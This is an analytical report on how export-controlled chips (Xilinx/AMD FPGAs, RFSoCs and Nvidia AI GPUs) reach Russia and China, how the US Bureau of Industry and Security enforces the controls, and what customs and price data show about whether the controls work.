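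It is still unclear who used the boards. ID Solution has links to a facial-recognition company, but its website suggests that it resells FPGAs to others. The boards seem more likely to have been used for testing new chip designs, the main purpose for which Xilinx sold the XCVU19P, than in drones or a supercomputer. People had thought that ID Solution bought parts for drone makers, but drones typically use chips that cost hundreds of dollars, not tens of thousands. The Insider suggests that its purchases could go into a supercomputer, but the XCVU19P seems an odd choice for one because it has few multipliers for its size.

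Procurement records sometimes identify the end user when customs records don't. For example, they show that a research centre of the FSB, Russia's security service, bought a $26,000 board in 2022. But a private company that buys from a reseller leaves no such record.

This kind of trade predates the war. From at least 2000 to 2014, a trader in San Francisco bought Xilinx FPGAs and other electronics from American companies and resold them to Russia through firms in Europe.

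### A $36,000 chip for $1,000

In September 2026, a project on a Chinese crowdfunding site was developing a system based on AMD's XCZU47DR, an RFSoC that needs an export licence for China because of its fast converters. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote on social media that the chip's official US price was $36,000 and that American companies buying in bulk paid about $4,000 to $5,000. He said the Chinese project had a quote of about $1,000. According to 快科技, he accused AMD of dumping American military chips in China at a quarter of the cost and called for a treason investigation.

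Shilov (2026) reports in *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'* that AMD blamed diversion. The company said that the case did not involve any direct AMD sale or shipment, and that any shipment to a restricted region would breach its policy. It also said that it investigates suspected diversion, reports illegal conduct to the authorities and stops doing business with the company responsible. This fairly narrow denial leaves open whether an AMD distributor, or a distributor's customer, supplied the chips.

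The price gap looks smaller when the Chinese quote is compared with the bulk price, which is four or five times as high, because few buyers who need hundreds of chips pay the list price. One commenter said that the chip was selling for about $800 in China and that $1,000 had been the previous year's peak. If so, the chip had an established resale market there, and the crowdfunding project didn't need a special deal with AMD.

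Resellers may sell below the manufacturer's price because they have, for instance, surplus stock from a cancelled order or chips removed from old telecoms equipment. Which of these reasons applies to the XCZU47DR, if any, isn't known. But a low price is weak evidence that AMD was the seller, because AMD had no obvious reason to charge a Chinese hobby project a quarter of what it charged its American customers.

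Delivery times raised further suspicion. Authorised dealers in the United States and Europe quoted 40 to 52 weeks for the chip, while the Chinese project promised to ship finished systems on 6 November. However, those quotes reflect the wait for new chips from the maker, and a reseller with stock can deliver at once. The difference suggests that China had a good deal of stock, but it does not show how the chips got there.

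Other people objected to the word "military". A commentator called Irrational Analysis replied that the XCZU47DR has many civilian uses and that most of these chips go to telecoms companies. This is a good answer to the charge that AMD was selling weapon parts, and it helps to explain why so many are in circulation. It doesn't address the charge of breaching export controls, because the licence requirement applies even if most buyers build base stations. Another user argued that military-specification parts cost more only because of certification. That could explain some of the price gap, but only if the $36,000 price was for a certified version.

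Tracing the chips would be very hard. The RFSoC family went into mass production in 2020, and 快科技 estimates that AMD and Xilinx have since sold the chips to dozens or even hundreds of companies around the world. Some may also have gone lawfully to a third country under the GBS exception before being sent on to China.

Patel later said the chip's appearance on a Chinese crowdfunding site for $1,000 showed a serious gap in the controls, whether or not AMD had sold it directly. The evidence supports this claim much better than the accusation of treason.

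### Orders in a defence institute's name

Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted ten company leaders for allegedly selling military-grade American chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China*, which cites Taiwan's United Daily News. The chips came from Texas Instruments and Analog Devices, which are best known for analogue chips. They weren't FPGAs, but radars use analogue chips to receive and digitise the echo, and often an FPGA to process it.

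The manufacturers required an end-user statement before shipping. The accused allegedly placed their orders in the name of Taiwan's defence research institute, then exported the chips labelled "Made in Taiwan". Investigators believe the chips eventually reached Chinese research units building missiles and military radars.

If the allegations are true, the manufacturers asked who the end user was and got a false answer. The answer was convincing because a friendly government's defence institute is the kind of customer that should want military-grade parts. The false label would have got the chips past a different check, since a freight company or customs officer who believes a chip is Taiwanese has no reason to ask about an American licence.

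Prosecutors can describe this case in more detail than journalists could describe the Uzbek one, partly because the companies were within Taiwan's jurisdiction. But an indictment is only an accusation, and where investigators think the chips ended up may be the hardest part to prove, since the laboratories are in China.

### Nvidia chips in China

AI chips reach China through some similar supply chains. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to describe three routes.

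Some Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted Nvidia chips fairly openly. C4ADS found at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the expected credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

A second group of chips came through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS identified 50 shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. The shipments averaged about $268,000 each, a little less than the price of one server with eight H100s.

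The third route involves far more money but much weaker evidence. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, which reportedly made it the largest importer of that hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS found a complicated ownership structure and says the ultimate owners may have ties to China. The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, not the value of chips that reached China. Any Chinese owners might not need to move the chips, because they could use them remotely.

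C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the available documents mention by name. This is convincing for the total, but the figures are a poor guide to which route matters most, because universities that publish their purchases are much easier to find than smugglers.

The Megaspeed case also raises the question of how much a manufacturer knows about where its chips end up. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in early December 2026, after an 11-hour interview in Congress, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Huang says Nvidia didn't know. A Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what the government had told the company.

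The letters matter because a seller that deliberately avoids finding out can still count as knowing. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). A specific government warning about Megaspeed would make Huang's defence much weaker. Without one, Nvidia could argue that it had sold to a large company in a friendly country and had no particular reason for suspicion.

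### Nvidia products in Russia

An investigation by Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, found that more than 300 companies had supplied Russia with Nvidia products worth $108 million. Yle examined customs records from February 2022 onwards. Several news sites reported the finding in December 2026, including Tom's Hardware, in Morales (2026), *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, and TechSpot, in *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). An early summary on the Latvian news site nra.lv, *"Nvidia" komponenti nonāk Krievijā, neskatoties uz sankcijām, tostarp no Somijas* (2026), gives Yle's figure as more than €100 million, so the $108 million appears to be the same sum in dollars. These reports are not independent evidence, because they all rely on Yle's investigation.

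Most of the 300 companies appeared in the records only once. China featured prominently, but there were also sellers in Thailand, Serbia, the United Arab Emirates and Finland. Nearly 80 of the companies have appeared on US or EU sanctions lists, but most have not. A company that makes only one shipment will probably have finished its business before any government lists it.

Luminor, a Finnish logistics company, supplied Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St Petersburg company under EU sanctions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*. Luminor's chief executive faces charges of violating sanctions and denies them. Another Finnish company, Finnlife, appears in the records of a separate delivery from Turkey to Mayak as the forwarding agent, which usually means that it handled customs papers and arranged transport. A forwarding agent may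 never own or see the chips, but it can be the only European company named on the documents. Finnlife's owner says that the company broke no sanctions and that EU customs authorities cleared everything it carried.

The headline figure covers Nvidia products in general. Most of them were already under US or EU sanctions when they were shipped, but the US controls on Russia are so broad that they can cover products too weak to train a large AI model.

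However, Yle's total probably leaves out a great deal. According to TechSpot, an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months in 2024, and records showed that 998 of them contained Nvidia H100s. Those servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total for all Nvidia products over more than four years. The most likely explanation is that Yle's search didn't count Nvidia chips inside another company's servers. The exports were legal under Indian law, so Indian customs had no reason to stop them.

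Russian customs figures can also miss chips that buyers say they received. The figures for 2024 showed imports of Intel processors falling by 95%, yet the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought over 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than the year before.

The Nvidia parts found in Russian weapons are mostly small computers, a different kind of product from the H100. Investigators dated the Jetson Orin module from the S-71M cruise missile to March 2025, three years after Nvidia stopped selling to Russia, so it can't have come from pre-war stock. They have found the same kind of module in attack drones. Nvidia told TechSpot in 2025 that it sells these modules to students, developers and start-ups, and that it would cut off any distributor it found violating US export controls. In November 2026, Jackson (2026), in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and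 Missiles*, counted nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 component records in Ukraine's public database.

### Tracking a chip and tracking a server

For tracking purposes, a Jetson module is much more like an FPGA than an AI server. It fits in a pocket, is cheap enough for a student to buy, and is sold through ordinary distributors. A weapons maker needs only a few for each drone.

Price decides how much checking a seller can afford. Suppose that a visit to a customer costs $2,000, an illustrative figure:

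| Order | Value | Cost of one visit as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten FPGAs of the type in the Azart radio | $2,270 | 88% |
| Ten XCZU47DRs at the US bulk price | About $45,000 | 4% |
| One XCVU19P | Over $80,000 | Under 2.5% |
| One server with eight H100s | $309,000 | 0.6% |

Experts who spoke to The Insider similarly thought it impractical to track chips that cost $10 each, but possible to locate a $100,000 chip and check what it is doing.

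The quantities buyers need make the difference larger. A few boxes of small FPGAs can supply a missile factory for a year. A buyer who wants 1,000 H100s has to obtain 125 servers, find a building for them and supply each with at least 5.6 kilowatts for its GPUs alone. The servers have to run for months or years to be worth the money, which gives investigators time to find them. An FPGA in a missile needs no building or network connection, and outsiders may not see it until someone recovers the wreckage.

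FPGAs also stay in circulation longer. Weapons makers still use designs from around 2000, so a chip can change hands many times over twenty years and still be worth smuggling. Its markings may also be little help in tracing it. The Insider sent AMD photographs of Xilinx chips advertised by a sanctioned Russian dealer, but the photographs showed no lot numbers that the manufacturer could use to trace a sale. Servers, by contrast, have individual serial numbers, and makers sell them to far fewer customers.

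Even so, the servers may still go untracked. The 1,111 Dell servers left India in large, valuable shipments that appeared in trade records, yet they reached Russia. The main difficulty is getting someone with legal authority to check the servers, and American inspectors cannot enter data centres in China or Russia at will. In Malaysia, an inspector might find every server where the importer said it would be and still not know whether a company in Beijing was using them remotely.

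The XCZU47DR may be the hardest of these chips to keep from barred buyers. A radar maker has reason to want it and the United States has reason to control it, but so many telecoms companies have bought it that a few hundred missing chips would attract no attention.

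## How the controls are enforced

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has 299 enforcement positions and 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, testimony to Congress by its head (Kessler, 2026). That is very few people to track American goods around the world, so BIS relies on sellers to check their customers and mostly steps in after those checks fail.

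### Customer checks and warning signs

A seller normally screens the buyer's name against the government's lists, then looks for warning signs, which BIS calls "red flags". BIS's published examples include an order that names a freight forwarder as the final destination, and packaging that doesn't suit the stated destination. A seller who finds a red flag can still ship the order, but only after finding a satisfactory explanation.

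The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Container Manufacturing Ltd* (2026) describes a nine-person Ohio company that sells machinery for making drink-can tops. From September 2022 the company periodically checked the lists for its Russian customer and found no match. But from 2023 the customs codes of its spare parts meant that they needed a licence for export to Russia, whoever the buyer was. In December 2024 the company's bank refused two payments, citing the embargo on Russia. The company consulted its lawyers, but it also asked the customer whether one of its partners could place the orders instead. A Turkish construction company then paid, and the shipping papers named it as the "direct consumer". BIS fined the Ohio company $1 million over parts worth $264,721.

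BIS charged the company with ten violations. For eight of them, BIS needed to show only that the company had exported the goods without the required licence, because civil liability doesn't depend on knowing the law. KPMG (2026) describes another manufacturer that sold about $400,000 of brushes to two Chinese companies on the Entity List and said it was unaware of the licence requirement. BIS still imposed a $1.7 million penalty, but suspended all of it for a year and will waive it if the company commits no further violations.

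The other two charges against the Ohio company were for acting with knowledge of a violation. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, and the bank's warning made it hard for the company to deny being aware of this.

What the seller knows matters even more when it ships a 3A991 FPGA to China, because the military rule may not apply without that knowledge. BIS therefore often has to prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) reports that in the Cadence case, the customer shared staff with the listed military university and the equipment was on the university's campus.

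Customer checks sometimes work. Prosecutors allege that three people tried to buy AI servers for China by inventing end users in Thailand (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). In October 2023, one of them ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained restricted chips, for $170 million. One company's compliance controls stopped the deal, and an order for another 500 servers also failed.

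### Licence conditions and visits

BIS can attach conditions when it approves a sale. Since January 2026, companies that want to sell Nvidia's H200 or similar chips to China have had to show that the sale won't reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product, and the Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures that include screening its own customers. Only the last condition directly concerns who will use the chips, and it depends on the buyer's honesty.

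BIS can also send officials to check whether a buyer exists and still has the goods. If each of the 25 officials overseas made, for example, two visits a week, that would be about 2,500 visits a year. For Nvidia products alone, Yle counted more than 300 suppliers to Russia. Officials also need the host government's cooperation, which is hardest to get in the countries that worry BIS most.

Visits to American exporters are easier. In March 2022, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) went to the Virginia warehouse of Eleview, a freight company whose website let people in Russia order American goods. According to the BIS *Order Relating to Eleview International Inc., Oleg Nayandin, and Vitaliy Borisenko*, the owner told them that he had attended training on export controls and shipped nothing that needed a licence. The agents explained the red flags and sent written guidance.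 Eleview then sent goods to Russia through Turkey, Finland and Kazakhstan until June 2023. The visit later made it much easier to prove that Eleview had known the rules.

### Seizure

If investigators learn of a shipment in time, they can seize the goods and ask a court to let the government keep them. In a Florida case, prosecutors say a fake property company in Tampa helped get 400 Nvidia A100 GPUs to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100 GPUs and one involving 50 H200 GPUs. Gerut reports that the government wants to keep the H200s.

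Of these penalties, only seizure keeps the chips from the buyer. It works better for servers than for FPGAs, because a box of small chips looks like any other box of electronics and investigators usually need a tip to find it.

### Fines

The maximum civil fine is twice the transaction's value or about $374,000, whichever is higher, according to testimony by BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026).

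In February 2026, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, paid the maximum fine of $252 million, the second-largest in BIS's history. BIS had put one of the company's customers, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, on the Entity List in 2020. Applied Materials then shipped ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon, to its Korean subsidiary for assembly and on to SMIC without a licence. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) counts 56 shipments, worth about $126 million.

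Applied Materials' compliance staff had relied on the "substantial transformation" test, according to Miller & Chevalier. Customs officials use that test to decide which country an import comes from, but it does not appear in the EAR. Some of the staff may have made an honest mistake. But BIS had sent the company an "is informed" letter in 2020, a notice that particular exports need a licence, and it cited evidence of active evasion afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026).

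Even the maximum may not deter a company that expects to get away with it. Suppose a company makes a 40% profit on illegal sales and the fine is twice their value. If the chance of being caught is *p*, it breaks even when

2 × *p* = 0.4

or when *p* is 20%. Below that, the sales pay on average, ignoring legal costs and damage to the company's reputation. Peters told Congress that the penalties were too low. He compared them with those for illegal arms exports, which can reach about $1.2 million for each transaction, however small.

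The fixed amount is already severe for sales of cheap chips. Ten of the FPGAs used in the Azart radio cost $2,270, so the maximum fine would be about 165 times the value of the sale. But a reseller in Hong Kong with no American assets can ignore the fine, and the American distributor that sold it the chips may have done nothing wrong.

Companies that report their own violations pay much smaller penalties. Bosch reported its sales to Huawei and agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million on goods worth $72.4 million. The penalty was half the value of the goods, a quarter of the rate that Applied Materials paid.

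### Denial of export privileges

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a person or company from buying, selling, storing, transporting or financing anything exported from the United States that is subject to the EAR. Nobody else may export such items to the target. A denial order could harm a company that depends on American chips far more than a fine would.

BIS often suspends a denial order and keeps it as a threat. *Export Enforcement Update* (Dibble and McBride, 2026) reports that it did so with Eleview and in the Applied Materials settlement.

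BIS can issue temporary orders against foreigners without a trial. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Privileges Suspended for Illegal Shipments to Russia* describes a 180-day order against three Russians and four companies in Cyprus, Latvia, Tajikistan and Russia. BIS believed that three of the companies had passed American goods to the fourth, which supplied electronics to the Russian military. Honest sellers can learn from such an order to stop dealing with the network, but its members can start again under another name.

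### Prosecution

The Justice Department handles criminal cases, in which an individual can face up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful, meaning roughly that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. Private messages can be the best evidence of that knowledge. In the Thai case, one of the accused allegedly told another to delete all references to China from a sales pitch because they would "draw attention from US government".

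The largest recent case concerns $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with diverting them to China, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand*. One of the three is Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, who has pleaded not guilty. The prosecutors allege that the servers went through a sham company in Southeast Asia. They did not charge Super Micro. At the $309,000 that Positron quotes for a server with eight H100s, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,000 servers.

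The best-known FPGA case is much smaller and took far longer to come to light. Pavel Flider, the San Francisco trader mentioned earlier, resold Xilinx FPGAs to Russia. The Insider reports that regulators occasionally looked into his company but were usually satisfied when he said the goods weren't going to Russia. The goods were going to Russian defence companies, which became clear only after investigators detained him and searched his home in 2015. He made a deal, informed on the other participants and received a large fine.

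American investigators could easily reach Flider, but he still traded for at least 14 years. The Insider calls him one of the few people caught illegally exporting electronics to Russia in two decades, so prosecutions are a poor measure of the size of this trade.

### Staff and money

The government wants to more than double BIS's enforcement staff. In *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, Torres (2026) gives the total budget shown below, and Kessler gives the other figures.

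| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

Congress has not approved the increase. Federal funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Trapnell (2026) reports in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* that legislators expect another temporary extension, which would generally keep agencies at existing funding levels. BIS may not get its full request later, either. For 2026 it asked for $303 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) and received $68 million less.

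Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). In fiscal year 2025, Peters said, the enforcement unit received $87 million and generated $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Cadence's combined penalties of $140 million probably account for about half of that, so the income depends on catching a few large companies. Finding a small FPGA smuggler may cost more than the fine brings in.

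The annual totals are also hard to compare, because the 2025 figure presumably includes criminal penalties as well as administrative ones. Kessler said that penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and that administrative penalties in 2026 were already double those of the year before. If the $324 million were all administrative penalties, the 2026 total would be about $648 million, but the two largest settlements he listed for that year add up to only $288 million.

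### Fines for exports to Russia

Very little of this money comes from cases about Russia. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that BIS has imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia since January 2025, totalling $5.6 million. It attributes the count to the law firm Gibson Dunn.

Published records confirm most of this. BIS announced the penalty against Haas, a machine tool maker, and its orders set out the penalties against Andritz, Eleview and Container Manufacturing. Akin Gump's *New Updates for 03-Oct-2025* (2025) summarises the order against Hallewell Ventures, a company that flew a private jet from the Maldives to Russia.

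| Company | Date | BIS penalty | What it sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haas | January 2025 | $1,500,000 | Machine-tool parts (Russia and China) |
| Andritz | July 2025 | $1,577,397 | Industrial parts |
| Hallewell | September 2025 | $374,474 | A private jet |
| Eleview | Late 2025 | $125,000 (suspended) | Telecoms equipment and other goods |
| Container Manufacturing | August 2026 | $1,000,000 | Parts for can-making machines |

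These five add up to $4.58 million. The sixth may be Teledyne FLIR, which BIS fined $1 million in February 2026 (Wise, *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million for Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports*). That would bring the total to $5.58 million. It would also fit YAC News's statement that two of the six cases involved China as well as Russia, although it isn't clear that the Teledyne FLIR case involved Russia. The reported total is therefore plausible, but only five of the six cases are confirmed.

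The Applied Materials fine alone is 45 times the $5.6 million, partly because chipmaking machines cost far more than spare parts, so the sales were larger. But none of the five confirmed cases was mainly about chips for Russian weapons. BIS has punished such a sale before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Illegal Exports to Russia Hit with $3.3 Million Penalty* describes an American company that sent Russia transistors suitable for radar. The company knew where they were going but hadn't kept up with the rules.

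Other signs suggest that Russia has become a lower priority. The Justice Department disbanded KleptoCapture, its task force on Russian sanctions and export violations, in February 2025. BIS added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year. According to YAC News, it resumed on 25 November 2026 by adding seven companies accused of diverting advanced computing chips.

### The Texas suits and the Senate inquiry

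Ukrainian victims of Russian air strikes are suing AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas. Most of the FPGAs found in Russian missiles came from Xilinx, which AMD bought, and Altera, which Intel bought.

The plaintiffs argue that the companies breached a duty under Texas law by allowing their components to fall into the wrong hands, and that the parts ended up in Shahed drones and in Kh-101 and Iskander-M missiles. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they did not make the sales themselves. Mouser denies the allegations. Gerut wrote in mid-May 2026 that the judge was due to hear arguments on that request the following week.

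The plaintiffs face a harder task than BIS does in a civil case. BIS can fine a company for one unlicensed shipment without showing that anyone was hurt, but the plaintiffs would probably have to connect a company's carelessness to a particular weapon, through several resellers. If the FPGA in a Kh-101 dates from 2004, the manufacturer may have sold it lawfully long before the invasion, so newer parts would make a stronger case. If the court lets the suits proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal records showing what the companies knew about their distributors, which may matter more than the damages.

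The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations has also examined chipmakers' compliance. It can demand documents and embarrass executives, but it can't fine companies. In September 2024 it reported that American technology was still reaching Russian weapons, often through Chinese smuggling networks. Gerut cites a Ukrainian analysis of 2,797 foreign components in those weapons, which traced 72% to the United States.

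### Checking where a chip is

Some legislators want AI chips to prove their own location, which would reduce the need for visits. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. It is usually closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed and the chip needs time to respond. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make the reply arrive sooner.

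Suppose an importer says that a server is in Singapore when it is in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A trusted server in Singapore would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply from the chip, whereas a chip in the same city could answer in one or two. Using a new random number each time prevents the importer from reusing a recorded answer. The chip's secret key prevents another computer in Singapore from answering instead, unless someone extracts the key.

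The method is less useful near borders. If a chip replies to a server in Hanoi in two milliseconds, it could be anywhere within 300 kilometres of that server, an area that includes part of southern China. The method also can't reveal remote users, and neither can an inspector's visit.

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. According to Gerut, it was still before Congress in May 2026 and was separate from the 21 bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had considered in a single session in April.

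Nvidia objects that building such controls into chips would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit and make foreign customers distrust American hardware. The security risk depends on the design. A chip that only answers a timing request gives an attacker less to exploit than one that can be switched off remotely, though both need extra software that could contain flaws. The loss of trust is harder to avoid, because a foreign customer can't easily confirm that the mechanism does nothing beyond its stated purpose.

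Nvidia also told Axios that smuggling is already a "losing proposition" because the company doesn't service diverted systems. If the $2.5 billion indictment is accurate, some buyers still thought those systems were worth buying.

Location checks suit AI servers, which normally stay connected to a network. If one stops responding, BIS has a reason to ask the importer about it. An FPGA in a missile or a warehouse has no such connection, so a failure to respond would not be grounds for an inquiry. The user also decides what circuits an FPGA contains and could leave out the one that responds to the check. A manufacturer could add a fixed circuit to new models, but that would not help with the XCV150s and other old chips already in circulation. A large FPGA card in a data centre could use much the same check as a GPU.

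## Whether the controls work

Whether export controls work depends on which of four outcomes one measures: how many chips the buyer gets, how much it pays, how long it waits, or whether it learns to make its own. Controls can still do damage when chips get through, if the buyer gets fewer of them, pays more or waits longer. Even stopping almost every shipment can achieve little if the buyer learns to make its own chips.

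| Measure | Data that could answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Volume delivered | Customs records that count chips by model | Smugglers mislabel goods, and governments hide records |
| Price paid | Invoices for the same part before and after the controls | Customs codes mix cheap and expensive chips |
| Weapons or AI models produced | Factory output, wreckage, tests of AI models | Nobody can see what the buyer would have produced without controls |
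| Growth of substitutes | Sales of domestic chipmakers, share of domestic parts in weapons | Domestic makers may grow for other reasons |

Governments care most about the third measure, but most of the research concerns the first two, because customs data exist.

### How many chips reach Russia

The Insider's minimum totals for the first two years of the war are $216 million of Xilinx products and $120 million of Altera products. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) cites the Russian outlet Verstka's calculation that over $75 million of Xilinx goods cleared customs in the first half of 2023. That is over $12.5 million a month, compared with an average of $9 million in The Insider's two-year total, so the trade was still substantial a year after the United States banned it.

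These totals don't show how many chips arrived, because chip prices vary widely. At American distributors' prices, $216 million would buy about 950,000 of the FPGAs used in the Azart radio, or 2,700 of the largest Xilinx parts. Neither source gives a pre-war figure for comparison.

Pre-war figures do exist for chips in general, but export and import records contradict each other. Kossek and Stewart (2024), in *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, looked at the four customs codes for integrated circuits in Tier 1 of the high-priority list. Other countries' export records show that shipments to Russia fell in 2022 and 2023 to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Russia's import records show a rise, from usually $50–150 million a month in 2020 and 2021 to about $200 million in mid-2023 and nearly $300 million that December.

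The best-known recent estimate uses the first kind of record. It comes from the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, which tracks all 50 kinds of goods on the list. In the first edition of the institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half in value. They also say that their method almost certainly undercounts these imports, and that China and Hong Kong seem to be two important sources of the error. Hong Kong is now Russia's largest supplier of Tier 1 chips, so the estimate is less reliable for chips than for the list as a whole.

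Even so, the first edition gives good reason to think that Russia lost some of its chip supply. Before the war, most of its Tier 1 chips came from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month. In December 2021 the figure jumped to $63 million, apparently because Russian buyers were stockpiling. Since then, reported shipments from Hong Kong have barely made up for the lost Dutch shipments alone.

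Russia has made it harder to tell whether the controls work. Russian customs entries include product descriptions, and some of those analysed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* name FPGAs, so an analyst could once have picked them out. But according to The Insider's *Covering their trail* (2025), about 180 categories of sanctioned goods, including integrated circuits, vanished from the Russian database in 2025. Companies that had imported only chips disappeared from the records, although tax data did not suggest that they were closing down.

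### What Russia pays

The evidence on prices is more consistent. Kossek and Stewart found that the value of Russia's chip imports rose while their total weight fell slightly. If monthly spending rose from $100 million, the middle of the pre-war range, to $200 million for the same weight, the price per kilogram doubled. Part of the increase could come from Russia buying better chips, since an expensive FPGA weighs about as much as a cheap one.

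Economists at the Bank of Finland have found similar price increases across sanctioned goods. The price of China's exports of these goods to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods exported to other countries, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Ma (2025) gives the example of ball bearings in *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so the unit price roughly doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2). Someone looking only at the value would have concluded that the controls had failed.

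In *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, a review of this research, Simola (2026) adds that Russian companies often rate the substitutes as worse than the goods they replaced. The price increase alone therefore understates the controls' effect.

The most dramatic figure comes from the second edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, in which Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) estimate that in 2025 Russia paid China a premium of about 300% on high-priority goods, or four times what China's other customers paid. But the premium across all of Russia's suppliers, compared with world prices, was below 50% for most of the war and seems to have shrunk recently. The 300% figure is also a poor guide to FPGAs, because Tier 1 was one of the two tiers with the smallest Chinese premiums, and Hong Kong rather than mainland China replaced Western suppliers in the two main chip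 categories. Russia already paid China more than others did in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the later rise.

Ordinary computer processors may be an exception. TechSpot reports that their prices in Russia have stayed fairly stable, with suppliers warning of rises of only 10–12% in 2025. This may be because chips that millions of people buy are easier to get than chips with a few specialised buyers.

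The evidence on FPGAs is mostly anecdotal. According to The Insider, one Russian businessman tried to buy an Altera Arria 10 from a Chinese online seller, who told him, "We can only do it on the black market." Another, buying for a large state corporation, was told to collect the goods in person and bring the money in suitcases. Kod Bezopasnosti, a Russian company that uses Xilinx chips in its security hardware, complained in 2022 of a shortage of imported parts for its network filters.

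Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) conclude in *Working Around Sanctions. What Cost to Russia?* that exporters raised their margins on sales to Russia, and so received most of the extra money Russia paid. The controls then work rather like a tax on Russia's imports that foreign traders collect.

A tax of this kind does little to stop missile production. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains $2,000 worth of restricted chips. A 300% premium on the chips adds $6,000, or 0.6%, to the cost of the missile, and no army would cancel a missile over that. The same premium on the same chips would add 12% to the cost of a $50,000 drone. (These prices are illustrative.) Shortages and delays can do more harm, because a factory that can't get one FPGA at any price can't finish the missile.

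Chips can keep arriving even if the controls make them harder and more expensive to obtain. A buyer who used to order from a Dutch distributor may now need two middlemen, a bank willing to take the payment and spare stock in case the next shipment fails. Finding a chip in wreckage doesn't show how difficult it was to buy.

### A drone with parts a few months old

On 12 August 2026, Ukrainian forces shot down a Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, near Kyiv. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Ukrainian intelligence report that lists nearly 100 foreign components in the wreckage. Of the twelve with readable dates, seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024.

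The newest parts were timing chips with markings consistent with the American company CTS, dated January, February and March 2026. A power diode attributed to Vishay, another American company, had the date code 2607, meaning the seventh week of 2026. In about six months, that diode went from the factory to a drone plant in Tatarstan and then, in a drone, to Kyiv. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, says such parts usually pass through three or four intermediaries, according to YAC News.

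This is the best evidence against the controls on Russia. These twelve parts cannot have come from pre-war stock, and the controls can have delayed their arrival only slightly. The controls also did not stop Russia from starting mass production in 2026 of the Geran-4, a new weapon full of American electronics.

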